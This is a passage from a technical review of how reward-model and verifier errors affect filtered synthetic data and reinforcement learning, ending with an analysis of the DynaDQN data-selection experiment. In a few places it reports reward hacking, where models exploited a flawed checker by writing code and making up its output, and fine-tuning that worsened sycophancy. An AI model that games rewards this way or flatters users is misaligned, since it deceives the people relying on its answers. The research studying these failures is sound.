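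But the highest-scoring examples are not always the most useful. *Confidence as a Reward* (2025) scored solutions by a model's confidence in them. The researchers generated 30 solutions to each problem in a mathematics training set and fine-tuned Llama3-8B on those with either the highest or the lowest confidence. The low-confidence solutions led to much better results, whichever of three models measured the confidence. The researchers suggest that a correct solution teaches more if the model is less certain of it.

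A threshold also discards information. *Unified Text-Image Generation with Weakness-Targeted Post-Training* (2026) compared filtering and weighting generated images by reward. Training on only the 57% of samples that scored at least 0.5 did not improve on the original model on most benchmarks, while training on all the samples, weighted by reward, did better on every one. Weighting also beat filtering in the earlier experiment with reducible loss.

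In *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) propose filtering answers by how reliable their reward scores are. They had a code model write ten answers to each of 164 programming problems, scored the answers with a reward model, and grouped those with similar scores. They repeated this ten times. The share of correct answers was consistent in groups with very high or very low scores, but varied more in groups with intermediate scores.

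Some of that variation arises because the standard error of a measured share of correct answers is largest when the true share is 50%, where it is more than twice as large as at 95%. Even a perfectly calibrated reward model would show the same pattern if its middle scores meant a 50% chance of being correct. The practical conclusion can still be right, because a middle score would then give little information about whether an answer is correct.

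Their method changes which answers PPO learns from. The model generates several answers to each problem, the reward model ranks them, and a filter picks one. The "best or random" filter picks the top answer half the time and a random one of the others the rest of the time. The "best or worst" filter picks the top or bottom answer with equal probability. The table also gives R², which measures how well a linear function of the reward predicts correctness on the filtered answers before PPO begins. The last three columns show accuracy in percent.

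| Training | R² | HumanEval | MBPP | LeetCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | | 74.2 | 70.8 | 15.2 |
| PPO, one answer per problem | | 78.1 | 73.8 | 25.2 |
| PPO, several answers, no filter | 0.886 | 80.2 | 75.0 | 29.8 |
| PPO, best answer only | 0.454 | 75.8 | 71.7 | 16.8 |
| PPO, best or random | 0.922 | 82.9 | 75.9 | 33.0 |
| PPO, best or worst | 0.952 | 82.4 | 76.2 | 30.4 |

Both mixed filters beat unfiltered PPO on all three benchmarks, but by small margins. The largest lead, 3.2 points on LeetCode, amounts to five of 160 problems, and with so few problems, sampling error alone gives each LeetCode score a standard error of more than three points. For each benchmark, Zhang and colleagues also report each method's best score from five training epochs, which can inflate the results by selecting for chance variation. The larger gains in their abstract, such as 7.9% on HumanEval,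 are relative changes, and the HumanEval figure compares their model with a different research group's.

The right filter depends on the training method. Keeping only the best answer failed badly in PPO, which learns by comparing good answers with bad ones. Ordinary fine-tuning needs only good answers, and a method that repeatedly fine-tuned a model on its own best answers reached 80.8% on HumanEval.

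The evidence that the filters work by avoiding unreliable scores is weaker. R² tends to rise whenever a filter keeps answers from both ends of the scale, even if the errors are equally large everywhere. In a second table in the paper, the best-or-random filter has an R² of 0.841, below the unfiltered 0.886, although the filter did better in training. On Ape210K, a set of school mathematics problems, this filter also raised accuracy from 82.1% to 83.8% when the reward came from an exact check against the known answer. An exact check has no unreliable middle range. The baseline there used one answer per problem, so some of the gain may come from having several answers to compare.

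Developers can also use a reward model to discard whole prompts. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *R.I.P*, had an eight-billion-parameter model write 64 answers to each user prompt, then trained it to prefer the best answer to the worst. They dropped prompts whose worst answer was short, had a low reward, or scored far below the best one, because they expected unclear prompts to produce poor and widely varying answers. Filtering raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which compares answers to everyday requests, by 9.4 points over training on the unfiltered prompts. Their headline result is that a 70-billion-parameter model rose from 67.5 to 82.9 on the Arena-Hard benchmark, but the lower score is from before any of this training, so the gain reflects the training as well as the filtering.

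### When an imperfect verifier is good enough

Training a model repeatedly on its own unfiltered answers can make it steadily worse, an effect called model collapse. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out how good a verifier must be to prevent this in a simple classification problem. A generator labels examples, and a share p of its labels is wrong. The verifier keeps correct labels with probability φ and wrong ones with probability ψ. With unlimited data, the model trained on the kept labels classifies perfectly if

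$$p < \frac{1}{1 + \psi/\phi}$$

and gets everything wrong if p is above this limit. Rearranging the condition gives pψ < (1 − p)φ, which means that more than half of the kept labels are correct. Every verifier in the table of error rates meets it, though the last one only just does.

The theorem assumes two equally common classes, a linear classifier, and verifier decisions that are independent across examples. With two classes, all wrong labels push the classifier in the same direction, so it reverses when most labels are wrong. Programs can fail in many ways, which may be why Zhou and colleagues found a gradual decline and still some gain at 25% precision. The human-written solutions in their training data may also have helped.

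Feng and colleagues also trained a transformer to predict the eigenvalues of small matrices. Its top-ranked answer was accurate to within 1% for 19.2% of matrices, but at least one of its 50 candidates was that accurate for 60.4%, so the model often generated a good answer without ranking it first. In an experiment on news summaries, they found that a stronger model isn't always a better selector. Training on Llama-2's summaries worked less well when the stronger Llama-3 selected them than when Llama-2 did.

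One successful round doesn't guarantee that further rounds will help. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied repeated rounds in linear regression, where the goal is to estimate the true coefficients θ* from noisy data. Their verifier has its own belief θ_c about the coefficients, and accepts a synthetic example with inputs x and output y if

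$$|y - x^\top\theta_c| \le r\,\lVert x\rVert + \sigma_c$$

Here r sets how strict the verifier is, and σ_c allows for noise. The distance Δ between θ_c and θ* is the verifier's bias. In each round, the current model generates new examples, the verifier filters them, and a new model is trained only on those that pass.

The expected squared error of the new estimate has three parts: noise from the limited number of synthetic examples, variance left over from the original estimate, and squared bias from the verifier. Filtering pulls the estimate toward θ_c, which reduces the variance but adds bias.

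A simplified case with one coefficient shows what can happen. Suppose there are plenty of synthetic examples, the original estimate is unbiased with variance 1, and every round moves it a fifth of the way toward θ_c. After k rounds, the expected squared error is

$$0.8^{2k} + (1 - 0.8^k)^2\,\Delta^2$$

With a bias of Δ = 1.2, this gives:

| Rounds | Variance | Squared bias | Expected squared error |
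|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 1.15 | 1.16 |
| No limit | 0.00 | 1.44 | 1.44 |

The verifier improves the model at first, but by the tenth round the model is worse than it was at the start. If Δ were below 1, the model would still end up better than it started, but worse than at its peak. With an unbiased verifier, it would keep improving.

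Yi and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to θ_c if the number of accepted examples keeps growing. A stricter verifier speeds up convergence but doesn't change the limit. The proof assumes that the true coefficients lie within distance r of θ_c and the synthetic inputs lie along a fixed set of perpendicular directions. It covers only training on synthetic examples, so mixing in real data could change the outcome.

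In their experiments, an image generator that started with 500 real images of handwritten digits improved for a while and then leveled off. Its best score was 21.2 on a measure of distance from real images, where lower is better, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained on 60,000 real images. The verifier had been trained on those 60,000 images, so it passed on information the generator lacked. With verifiers trained on fewer real images, the generator leveled off early or got worse. In a test on news summaries, scores rose and then stabilized over 15 rounds. That verifier measured overlap with the reference summaries, which was also the test measure, so the experiment could not show a model converging on a verifier's errors.

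Even an unbiased verifier can be too strict. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) also studies linear regression, but its verifier compares each answer with the correct output and accepts any answer within a distance δ of it. The synthetic inputs are random, and the generator adds noise of size σ̃ to its answers, much as language models sample at random. If the pretrained model has d coefficients estimated from n real examples, its typical error is about √(d/n). The results fall into four regimes, depending on the relative sizes of δ, σ̃ and this error.

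Some randomness in the answers can improve the retrained model. When the added noise is larger than the old model's error, the verifier accepts a varied set of answers centered close to the truth. If the developer then retrains all the coefficients and enough answers pass, the error inherited from the old model shrinks roughly in proportion to (δ/σ̃)⁴, so halving the threshold δ would cut this inherited error to about a sixteenth. When the added noise is small, the verifier mostly accepts inputs on which the old model was already accurate, and the new model learns less from them.

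A stricter threshold can increase prediction error when the developer retrains only some of the coefficients, as in fine-tuning methods that update only part of a model. Errors in the frozen coefficients add noise to the training of the others, and a stricter threshold leaves fewer examples to average out this noise. As the threshold tightens, prediction error can therefore fall at first and then rise. These results assume Gaussian inputs and noise, far more real examples than coefficients, and enough accepted examples. They do not give a threshold for language models.

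A biased filter can also affect a language model's behavior beyond accuracy. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned models that researchers had given particular flaws, using answers selected by Skywork-Reward-V2, a widely used reward model. This tended to weaken some of the flaws, but it worsened sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

### Wrong rewards in reinforcement learning

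A verifier's verdict can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, which is then called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *GradAlign* chose problems for this kind of training. In RLVR, a false rejection trains the model away from a correct answer rather than just losing an example.

Researchers disagree about how much error RLVR can tolerate. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, a model trained with inverted rewards on 40% of the questions scored 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without errors. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct reference answers with the model's most frequent wrong answer. In most settings, results stayed close to those with clean data when up to 30% of the answers were wrong. Qwen models kept improving on mathematics and science with 70% of the answers wrong, while Llama models did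 worse once 50% were wrong.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) argues that some of the apparent tolerance of wrong answers came from faulty data. An earlier study had reported that a model trained on entirely wrong answers came within 5% of one trained on correct answers. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of the supposedly wrong answers and found that eight were correct, either because the problem had several valid answers or because the checker had failed to recognize the same answer in another format. They then cleaned the dataset using GPT-5 models and manual checks, removing 16.4% of it.

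Trained with the remaining 12,769 wrong answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than when trained with correct ones, and 10.0 and 8.5 points lower on problems from two mathematics competitions. Rewarding the model only for putting its answer in a box gave about the same scores as training with the wrong answers. The drop in score, averaged over the benchmarks, grew with the share of wrong answers, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%.

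They also tested ordinary human mistakes. They took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and corrected 372 of them (62%). Across five models, accuracy was 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the original examples than after training on the corrected ones. This is stronger evidence than the synthetic test of what happens in practice because nobody designed the errors, though the error rate is unusually high.

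Much of the disagreement comes from comparing different kinds of noise. If a verifier flips rewards at random, it doesn't consistently reward any particular wrong answer, and correct answers still earn more on average. A wrong reference answer, however, rewards the same mistake every time. In Zhu and Kang's synthetic data, these mistakes came from the model itself, so it could easily repeat them, and it earned 149% more reward during training than on clean data.

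An error that the model can reliably trigger is even more dangerous. The table gives examples from the studies above and from a controlled experiment in Gupta and Joshi's review, in which the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "python".

| Kind of error | Typical effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips | Slower learning | 72.0% instead of 75.9% with 40% of questions flipped |
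| Wrong reference answers | Steady loss as their share grows | 1.5 points at 10%, 9.8 points at 100% |
| A trigger the model can produce | Stalled learning or collapse | 0.6% instead of 85.6% |

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied programming problems whose tests accept some wrong programs. Training did not make the wrongly accepted programs more common, and accuracy on new problems stayed within a margin the researchers had set in advance. Still, nearly half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, mostly on problems that a check before training could have identified.

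More training doesn't always make up for reward errors, even random ones. In the theory presented in *Rate or Fate?* (2026), errors mostly slow learning if J = 1 − f − g is positive and reverse it if J is negative, where f and g are the error rates defined earlier. But in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, small Qwen models trained with noisy rewards on school mathematics problems still lagged behind after a substantial increase in the number of answers per problem.

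If the error rates are known, a developer can correct the rewards. Cai, Wang and Liu (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers*, allow for different rates of false acceptance and false rejection. Their "backward" correction replaces each reward r, which is 0 or 1, with

$$\hat r = \frac{r - f}{1 - f - g}$$

For example, if the verifier accepts 5% of wrong answers (f) and rejects 30% of correct ones (g), the corrected reward is about 1.46 for an accepted answer and −0.08 for a rejected one. Averaged over the verifier's errors, a correct answer then gets exactly 1 and a wrong one 0. The corrected rewards become very noisy when J = 1 − f − g is close to zero. A "forward" correction needs only the false rejection rate, g, which a small language model can estimate by rechecking some rejected answers. Both corrections beat uncorrected training,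 and Cai and colleagues found the forward one more stable under heavy noise. With real verifiers, Gupta and Joshi reported gains of 1.2 to 2.8 points over a rule-based reward.

The corrections assume that the verifier's errors depend only on whether an answer is correct. A wrong reference answer breaks this assumption, because it makes the verifier err every time on one question and not at all on others. Zhu and Kang used the true error rates in the forward correction, and it still failed to recover the lost accuracy.

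It is still unclear which kind of error does more harm in RLVR. *Rate or Fate?* reports that false acceptances are often worse at the same J. In its coding experiments, accuracy was 20.8% with clean rewards, 16.0% when most errors were false rejections and 14.6% when most were false acceptances. Zhou and colleagues repeated their comparison with RLVR, introducing one type of error at a time at a 25% rate, and their results suggest that false rejections are worse. The model trained with false rejections wrote correct answers 60.8% of the time during training, compared with 69.6% with a clean verifier. It also scored 1.9 points lower on new problems than the model trained with false acceptances, but this difference could be due to chance.

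The share of correct answers may explain the conflict, though neither study tested this. When about 70% of answers are correct, a 25% false rejection rate makes about 17% of all rewards wrong, while a 25% false acceptance rate makes only about 8% wrong. When most answers are wrong, as in the coding experiments of *Rate or Fate?*, false acceptances at the same rate make more rewards wrong than false rejections do.

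### Do more accurate graders produce better data?

Developers often choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that accuracy on its benchmark strongly predicted how well a reward model picks the best of several answers, a task many filters also perform. For reinforcement learning, high accuracy was necessary but not sufficient, because results also depended on how well the reward model suited the training setup.

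The studies that Gupta and Joshi review suggest that improving accuracy helps most when accuracy is low. In one study, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made a model worse than before, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Above that level, further gains in accuracy can help only a little. The verifier xVerify was far more accurate than a common rule-based checker, but using it as the reward added only 0.8 points. Training with a judge that worked through a checklist produced better models than training with specialized reward models, although the judge was less accurate on the original RewardBench.

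These results come mostly from reinforcement learning. There is less direct evidence on filtering, but one reason to expect a loose link is that accuracy counts rejecting a correct answer and accepting a wrong one as equal errors. Suppose again that 300 of 1,000 answers are correct. A verifier that rejects half of the correct answers and accepts no wrong ones is 85% accurate, and all the answers it keeps are correct. A verifier that accepts every correct answer and 150 wrong ones is also 85% accurate, but a third of the answers it keeps are wrong. Under the proportional rule from the programming experiment, training on the same number of examples from the second verifier would produce only two thirds of the gain from the first.

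A developer can measure precision by checking a random sample of the accepted answers. If 170 of 200 are correct, the estimate is 85% with a standard error of 2.5 points. The sample should come from the model that will write the training data, and it should include enough hard problems to estimate precision on them separately, since it is likely to be lowest there.

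## Synthetic rollouts in data selection: theory and a direct test

When a reward model filters answers, a developer can check a sample of the answers it keeps. In a Dyna program, the predicted rewards themselves become training data for the policy, and nobody measures the real reward of most imagined steps. The harm from wrong predictions then depends on how large the errors are and whether they repeat.

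### How far imagined returns can be from real ones

Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, analyze programs that train a policy on imagined experience. These programs use two learned models. A dynamics model predicts the next state, and a reward model predicts the reward. Let J(π) be the real return of a policy π, meaning its total reward when each further step counts γ times as much as the one before. Let Ĵ(π) be the return that the learned models predict. If ε_rew and ε_dyn are the largest errors the reward and dynamics models make for any state and action, then

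$$|J(\pi) - \hat J(\pi)| \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}}{1-\gamma} \;+\; \frac{\gamma L_r (1+L_\pi)}{(1-\gamma)\big(1-\gamma L_f(1+L_\pi)\big)}\,\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$$

The constants L_f, L_r and L_π measure how sharply the dynamics, the reward and the policy respond to small changes in their inputs. The proof requires γL_f(1 + L_π) to be below 1, so that errors in the state don't grow faster than discounting shrinks them. In the reward term, each step adds an error of at most ε_rew, and the discounts 1 + γ + γ² + … add up to 1/(1 − γ). The dynamics term is larger and more complicated because a wrong state leads to wrong actions, which lead to further wrong states.

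In data selection, the dynamics term is zero, because the result of adding a cluster is known in advance. Episodes are also short. With γ = 0.99 and a reward error of 0.1, the bound for an endless task is 0.1/0.01 = 10. For an episode of four additions, it is

$$0.1 \times (1 + 0.99 + 0.98 + 0.97) \approx 0.39$$

By the same argument as the 2ε rule for subsets, the policy that scores best in synthetic rollouts can be worse than the truly best policy by at most twice this, or 0.79. That is still a large gap. On the cluster study's reward scale, ignoring the slight discount, it means a validation loss about 48% higher.

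Actual losses are usually much smaller than the bound. Timor and colleagues compared the two in 525 simulated control problems. The bound held every time, but at the median it was about 65 times the actual difference in return. The ratio was about 29 on a standard family of control problems and 286 on a synthetic one. But in the most extreme cases, the difference reached 99.9% of the bound. The bound is therefore more useful for seeing where error comes from than for predicting how much a policy will lose.

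They also measured how quickly each model improves with data. In a simulated environment, each doubling of the data nearly halved the reward model's squared error but reduced the dynamics model's error by only about 7%. This suggests that data selection is the easier case, because only the reward is unknown. But the rewards in that experiment had no noise, and the reward model had the same architecture as the network that generated the rewards. The smallest training set also had 2,000 samples, which is the most rewards the cluster study's DQN measures in all 500 episodes.

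### Noise averages out and bias doesn't

The clearest results on reward error concern REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method from 1992. After each rollout, it changes the policy's weights θ to make the actions taken more likely, in proportion to the reward that followed. With K rollouts of H steps, its estimate of the best direction is

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(w_{k1}\,G_{k1} + w_{k2}\,G_{k2} + \dots + w_{kH}\,G_{kH}\big)$$

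where G_kt is the discounted sum of observed rewards in rollout k from step t onward, and w_kt is the gradient, with respect to θ, of the log probability of the action taken at that step. Suppose every observed reward is the real one plus noise with mean zero and variance σ², drawn independently each time. Timor and colleagues prove that the estimate still equals the true gradient on average, and that the noise adds at most

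$$\frac{\sigma^2 H W^2}{K(1-\gamma)^2}$$

to its variance. Here W² measures how strongly the probabilities of actions respond to the weights. The average stays correct because the formula only multiplies rewards by other numbers and adds them up, so errors that average zero contribute zero on average. More rollouts also shrink the added variance.

The variance bound is very loose for short episodes. For four steps and γ = 0.99, H/(1 − γ)² is 40,000. The proof replaces a sum over the steps so far with an infinite one. Keeping the finite sum would give about 30.

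Bias behaves differently. If the observed reward is r(s, a) + b(s, a), where b is a fixed function of the state and action, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat g - g\rVert^2 = \frac{\text{Var}(\hat g^{(1)})}{K} + \lVert \nabla_\theta B(\theta) \rVert^2$$

where g is the true gradient, ĝ⁽¹⁾ is the estimate from one rollout and B(θ) is the total bias that the policy collects on average. Only the first term shrinks with more rollouts. A bias that is the same for every action does no harm in episodes of fixed length, because every policy collects the same amount of it.

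A small example shows both effects. A policy with a single weight chooses between cluster A, with a real reward of 0.5, and cluster B, with a real reward of 0.3. It picks each half the time. The true gradient is 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.05, which is positive, so the policy should choose A more often. The first case adds Gaussian noise to the reward, with a standard deviation of 0.4, twice the difference between the clusters. The second case has no noise but always adds 0.3 to B's reward. The gradient becomes 0.25 × (0.5 − 0.6) = −0.025, which favors B. The table gives the chance that an update moves the policy toward the worse cluster.

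| Rollouts per update | Noisy rewards | Biased rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 24% | 60% |
| 100 | 4% | 82% |
| 400 | Under 0.1% | 97% |

Gupta and Joshi point out that random errors can still lower final accuracy in verifier-based training when the training budget is fixed. The cluster study fixes this budget at 500 episodes per policy.

### When to pay for more accurate rewards

If a developer can choose between noisy rewards that take little compute and accurate ones that take more, the variance formula gives a simple rule. Let c be the cost of measuring the rewards in one rollout and σ²(c) the noise variance at that cost. A budget of B pays for K = B/c rollouts, so the noise term is proportional to

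$$c\,\sigma^2(c)$$

The developer should choose the cost that makes this product smallest. Timor and colleagues work through several cases:

- If extra spending reduces the variance more than proportionally, the most accurate rewards are best.
- If it reduces the variance less than proportionally, or if some noise remains at any price, the cheapest rewards are best, and the savings should go into more rollouts.
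- If the variance falls in a straight line and reaches zero at some price, the cheapest and the perfect rewards are both better than anything in between.

In the cluster study, the accuracy reward takes about 90 seconds for a set of four clusters, and the validation-loss reward takes 5 seconds. By this rule, the accuracy reward is worth using only if its noise variance, on a comparable scale, is less than one eighteenth of the validation-loss reward's. This comparison leaves out any difference in bias.

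Averaging several proxy runs is a borderline case, because four runs take four times as much compute and cut the variance to a quarter, so the product stays the same. But the rule counts only the variance from reward noise. The policy's random choices also add variance to the gradient, and more rollouts reduce that too. With 400 measurements in the two-cluster example, it is better to measure 400 rollouts once each, which gives the gradient a variance of 0.0002, than to measure 100 rollouts four times each, which gives 0.0005.

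The opposite can be true when a developer ranks subsets and keeps the best. When the correlation between score and value was 0.3, rescoring the same candidates brought a larger gain than scoring additional ones. A policy gradient averages the errors of all its rollouts, but a developer who keeps only the top-ranked subset doesn't average out the error in its score.

The rule assumes that each prediction has independent noise, which is not true of a learned reward model's errors. If we ignored this, the rule would always favor a learned reward model, because its predictions take almost no compute.

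### Why a learned model repeats its errors

A trained network always gives the same prediction for the same input, so its error for adding cluster B to a particular selection is a fixed number. This number is b(s, a) in the bias formula.

This is true even if the error began as noise. Suppose one lucky proxy run overstates B's reward by 0.3 and the network fits that measurement. Errors would tend to cancel across many networks, each trained on fresh measurements, but the policy learns from only one, so every query about B returns the same error. Extra imagined steps then bring the policy closer to the best policy for the wrong rewards.

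Retraining the network on new measurements can correct the error if some of them involve B. The measurements are likely to include B when the network overrates it, because the policy will then choose B in real episodes, but less likely to when the network underrates it.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested how random and repeated checker errors affect reinforcement learning. They trained language models on sums of decimal numbers and added errors to an otherwise exact checker. Random errors at rates of 20% and 50% mostly delayed learning. Rejecting correct answers in a certain format also only delayed learning, because the models learned to avoid that format.

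Repeated false acceptances did more harm. When the checker also accepted answers close to the correct one, it was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50. Nearly every attempt then earned the full reward, so the models had little to learn from, and accuracy stalled. Accuracy also stalled when the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly". When the word was "python" instead, accuracy collapsed to 0.6%, as mentioned earlier. Models trained with "Certainly" still did the arithmetic, while those trained with "python" wrote code and made up the code's output.

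The checker's overall error rate did not predict these results. In one comparison, a one-sided error led to collapse, while a two-sided version with more errors only made accuracy stall. How often a single trigger worked did matter, and Gupta and Joshi note that the models did not exploit one that worked only half the time. A fixed reward model lacks this randomness and overrates the same selection every time. But a policy that picks from 64 clusters has fewer ways to find errors than a model that can write any text, so these results show the damage repeated errors can do without establishing how often it will occur in data selection.

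### DynaDQN step by step

Jha and colleagues tested synthetic rollouts directly with DynaDQN, which adds a learned reward model to the DQN from their cluster study. It works roughly as follows:

1. The DQN adds a cluster, the proxy model measures the reward, and the program stores this real step in the replay buffer.
2. Four neural networks, each with five layers and different random starting weights, train on the real steps. They learn to predict the reward for adding a given cluster to a given selection.
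3. The program draws 32 pairs of a selection and a cluster, and averages the four predictions for each pair.
4. It discards a pair if the standard deviation of the four predictions is above a fixed threshold.
5. It puts the remaining imagined steps in the replay buffer, where each has half the weight of a real step. It deletes them after four episodes.
6. The DQN learns from real and imagined steps by its usual rule.

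Only the reward of an imagined step can be wrong, and the half weight limits the influence of a wrong reward. Deleting old steps lets the program replace early predictions with newer ones, which should be better if the networks have improved.

The disagreement test removes pairs for which the networks have learned different things. It can't remove an error that they share. In this invented example, the selection already contains games and banking apps, and the threshold is 0.05:

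| Cluster to add | Four predictions | Standard deviation | Real reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messaging apps | 0.42, 0.45, 0.47, 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.45 | Kept, accurate |
| Puzzle games | 0.38, 0.41, 0.43, 0.42 | 0.02 | −0.08 | Kept, wrong |
| Weather apps | 0.10, 0.45, 0.70, 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.45 | Discarded, accurate |

All four networks overrate puzzle games because that cluster did well in selections that included no other games. The average for weather apps is exactly right, but the program discards it. Language models that act as judges also often share errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine of them provide only about as much information as two independent votes. DynaDQN's networks, which share a design and training data, may be no more independent.

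The program can also produce many more imagined steps than real ones. An episode of four additions gives four real steps and up to 128 imagined ones. Imagined steps last four episodes, so the buffer holds at most 512 of them. At half weight, they could still outweigh the 40 real steps after ten episodes by more than six to one. After 500 episodes, the real steps would outweigh them by almost eight to one, if the buffer keeps every real step. Imagined experience therefore has the most influence early, when the reward model has the least data. The actual balance depends on how many pairs the program discards, and the paper gives neither that number nor the threshold.

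### DynaDQN against DQN

The table gives the target model's test accuracy in percent.

| Method | ANLI | GooglePlay | MetaHate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 57.60 | 65.60 | 69.40 | 44.27 |
| DynaDQN | 52.96 | 61.94 | 50.50 | 45.11 |
| Difference | −4.64 | −3.66 | −18.90 | +0.84 |
| Random 5% | 54.20 | 58.30 | 72.60 | 40.90 |

DynaDQN does worse than DQN on three of the four datasets. On ANLI and MetaHate, it also does worse than a random subset. Its small gain over DQN on MMLU is within the test set's sampling error, but the three losses are each more than three standard errors, which is too large for sampling error to explain.

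Jha and colleagues conclude that the synthetic rollouts did not help, "possibly due to inaccurate reward model leading to noisy rewards". The paper does not test this explanation, since it reports no measure of the reward model's accuracy and no comparison of predicted and measured rewards. The word "noisy" may also be misleading. If wrong predictions hurt the policy, theory suggests that repeated errors were the main problem, because fresh noise would have partly averaged out.

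The results also don't show whether Dyna can learn from fewer real measurements, as it did in Sutton's maze, which is its main expected benefit. DynaDQN seems to have had the same 500 real episodes as DQN, and any early advantage could have disappeared by then. A fairer test of imagined steps would also compare the two after 50 or 100 episodes.

### Other possible causes

The simplest rival explanation is variation between runs. Each score seems to come from one run, and DQN's own results changed about as much when Jha and colleagues changed small parts of its design:

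| Dataset | Range of four DQN versions | Average of the four | DynaDQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI | 52.9–57.6 | 55.4 | 53.0 |
| GooglePlay | 61.8–65.6 | 64.0 | 61.9 |
| MetaHate | 60.9–69.4 | 66.2 | 50.5 |

On ANLI and GooglePlay, DynaDQN falls just inside the range. The main comparison uses the DQN version that scored highest on all three datasets, so the winner's curse may exaggerate the gap. Against the average DQN version, DynaDQN's losses on ANLI and GooglePlay shrink to a little over two points. The loss on MetaHate is much larger than the variation in the table, but accuracy on that dataset depends heavily on the mix of labels. Changing only the proxy shifted one DQN version's accuracy there by 31 points. If DynaDQN and DQN were equally good, DynaDQN would still lose on at least three of four datasets about 31% of the time.

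The reward model may also have had too few measurements. There are about 2.7 million ways to add a cluster to a selection of up to three others, and 500 episodes measure fewer than 0.1% of them. Training starts after five episodes, which yield at most 20 rewards, but each network has at least about 200,000 weights. Scarce data is probably not the whole explanation. CLIMB-Disc, which measures the sets its reward model recommends, matched or beat DQN on GooglePlay and MetaHate with 1,600 measurements. It learned from complete sets spread across the space, while DynaDQN's later measurements concentrate on selections its policy already tends to choose.

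CLIMB-Disc's network predicts the score of a set, while DynaDQN's networks predict the change in score from adding a cluster. That change is the difference between two noisy measurements. If each has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the noise in the change has a standard deviation of about 0.14. When real rewards are added up over an episode, most of this noise cancels, provided the program reuses each score as the starting point for the next step. If one score is 0.1 too high, the reward for that step is 0.1 too high and the next is 0.1 too low. The errors in four separate predictions don't have to cancel this way. The predicted total for the same four clusters could even depend on the order in which they are added, which is impossible for the real total.

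The first addition causes a further problem because it lowers the loss far more than later ones. In the earlier app-review episode, the rewards were 2.80, 0.45, −0.08 and 0.45. A model that predicted 2.80 for the first addition and the average of the other three rewards for each later one would have an R² of 0.96 without having learned anything about which clusters to choose. Squared-error training could likewise produce a model that fits the large first reward but misses the small differences between later choices.

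Q-learning could turn even unbiased errors into harmful ones. REINFORCE uses rewards only in sums, but a DQN's training target contains the highest estimated value among the available clusters. That maximum tends to select values that are too high. van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, cite an earlier result for m actions whose estimates have random errors spread evenly between −ε and ε. The target is then too high by up to

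$$\gamma\,\varepsilon\,\frac{m-1}{m+1}$$

With 63 clusters left to choose from, errors of up to 0.2 and γ = 0.99, this overestimate is 0.19, almost as large as the largest single error. The value of the first addition depends on three later choices, so it could be too high by about 0.57 in total.

Overestimation is harmless if it affects every action equally, but van Hasselt and colleagues found that it hurt DQN's performance in some Atari games. DQN's value estimates rose far above the rewards it earned, and its scores dropped when the overestimation began. Their remedy, Double DQN, uses one network to choose the best next action and a second to estimate that action's value. This made the estimates more accurate and led to much higher scores on several games. According to *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025), Double DQN only partly removes the bias.

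Ordinary DQN has this problem too, so the maximum alone can't explain why DynaDQN did worse. Imagined rewards would have to make the problem worse, for instance by repeatedly giving some clusters the same inflated reward. They could also reduce it, since imagined steps cover selections the DQN has never visited, whose values it would otherwise have to extrapolate.

Finally, the measured reward may have been at fault. The imagined steps could have worked as intended and led DynaDQN to sets with a higher measured reward than DQN's, even though those sets were worse for the target model. This is plausible on MetaHate, where DQN itself did worse than a random subset. The paper doesn't report the measured rewards of the final sets, which would help settle this.

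### An experiment that would separate the causes

The full problem has too many sets to measure them all, but a version with 16 clusters has only 2,517 possible selections of up to four clusters, including the empty one. At 5 seconds each, measuring all of them takes about three and a half hours, or about 17 hours with five seeds each. A researcher could store the results in a table. Every version of the program could then look up its rewards instead of training a proxy, so repeating each version with 100 seeds would take little compute.

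For real steps, every version would get one of the five measurements at random. The versions would differ in where the imagined rewards come from and in how the program learns from them:

| Imagined rewards | Learning rule | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | DQN | Baseline |
| Four networks, as in DynaDQN | DQN | Whether the original loss reappears |
| Average of the five measurements | DQN | Whether nearly exact imagined rewards help |
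| The average plus new noise each time | DQN | Harm from fresh noise |
| The average plus a fixed error for each pair | DQN | Harm from repeated errors |
| Networks that predict set scores, then subtract | DQN | Harm from learning differences |
| None, and four networks | Double DQN | Harm from the maximum |

At each position in the episode, the added noise and the fixed errors should have the same variance as the networks' real errors. Any difference between those two versions would then come from repetition alone.

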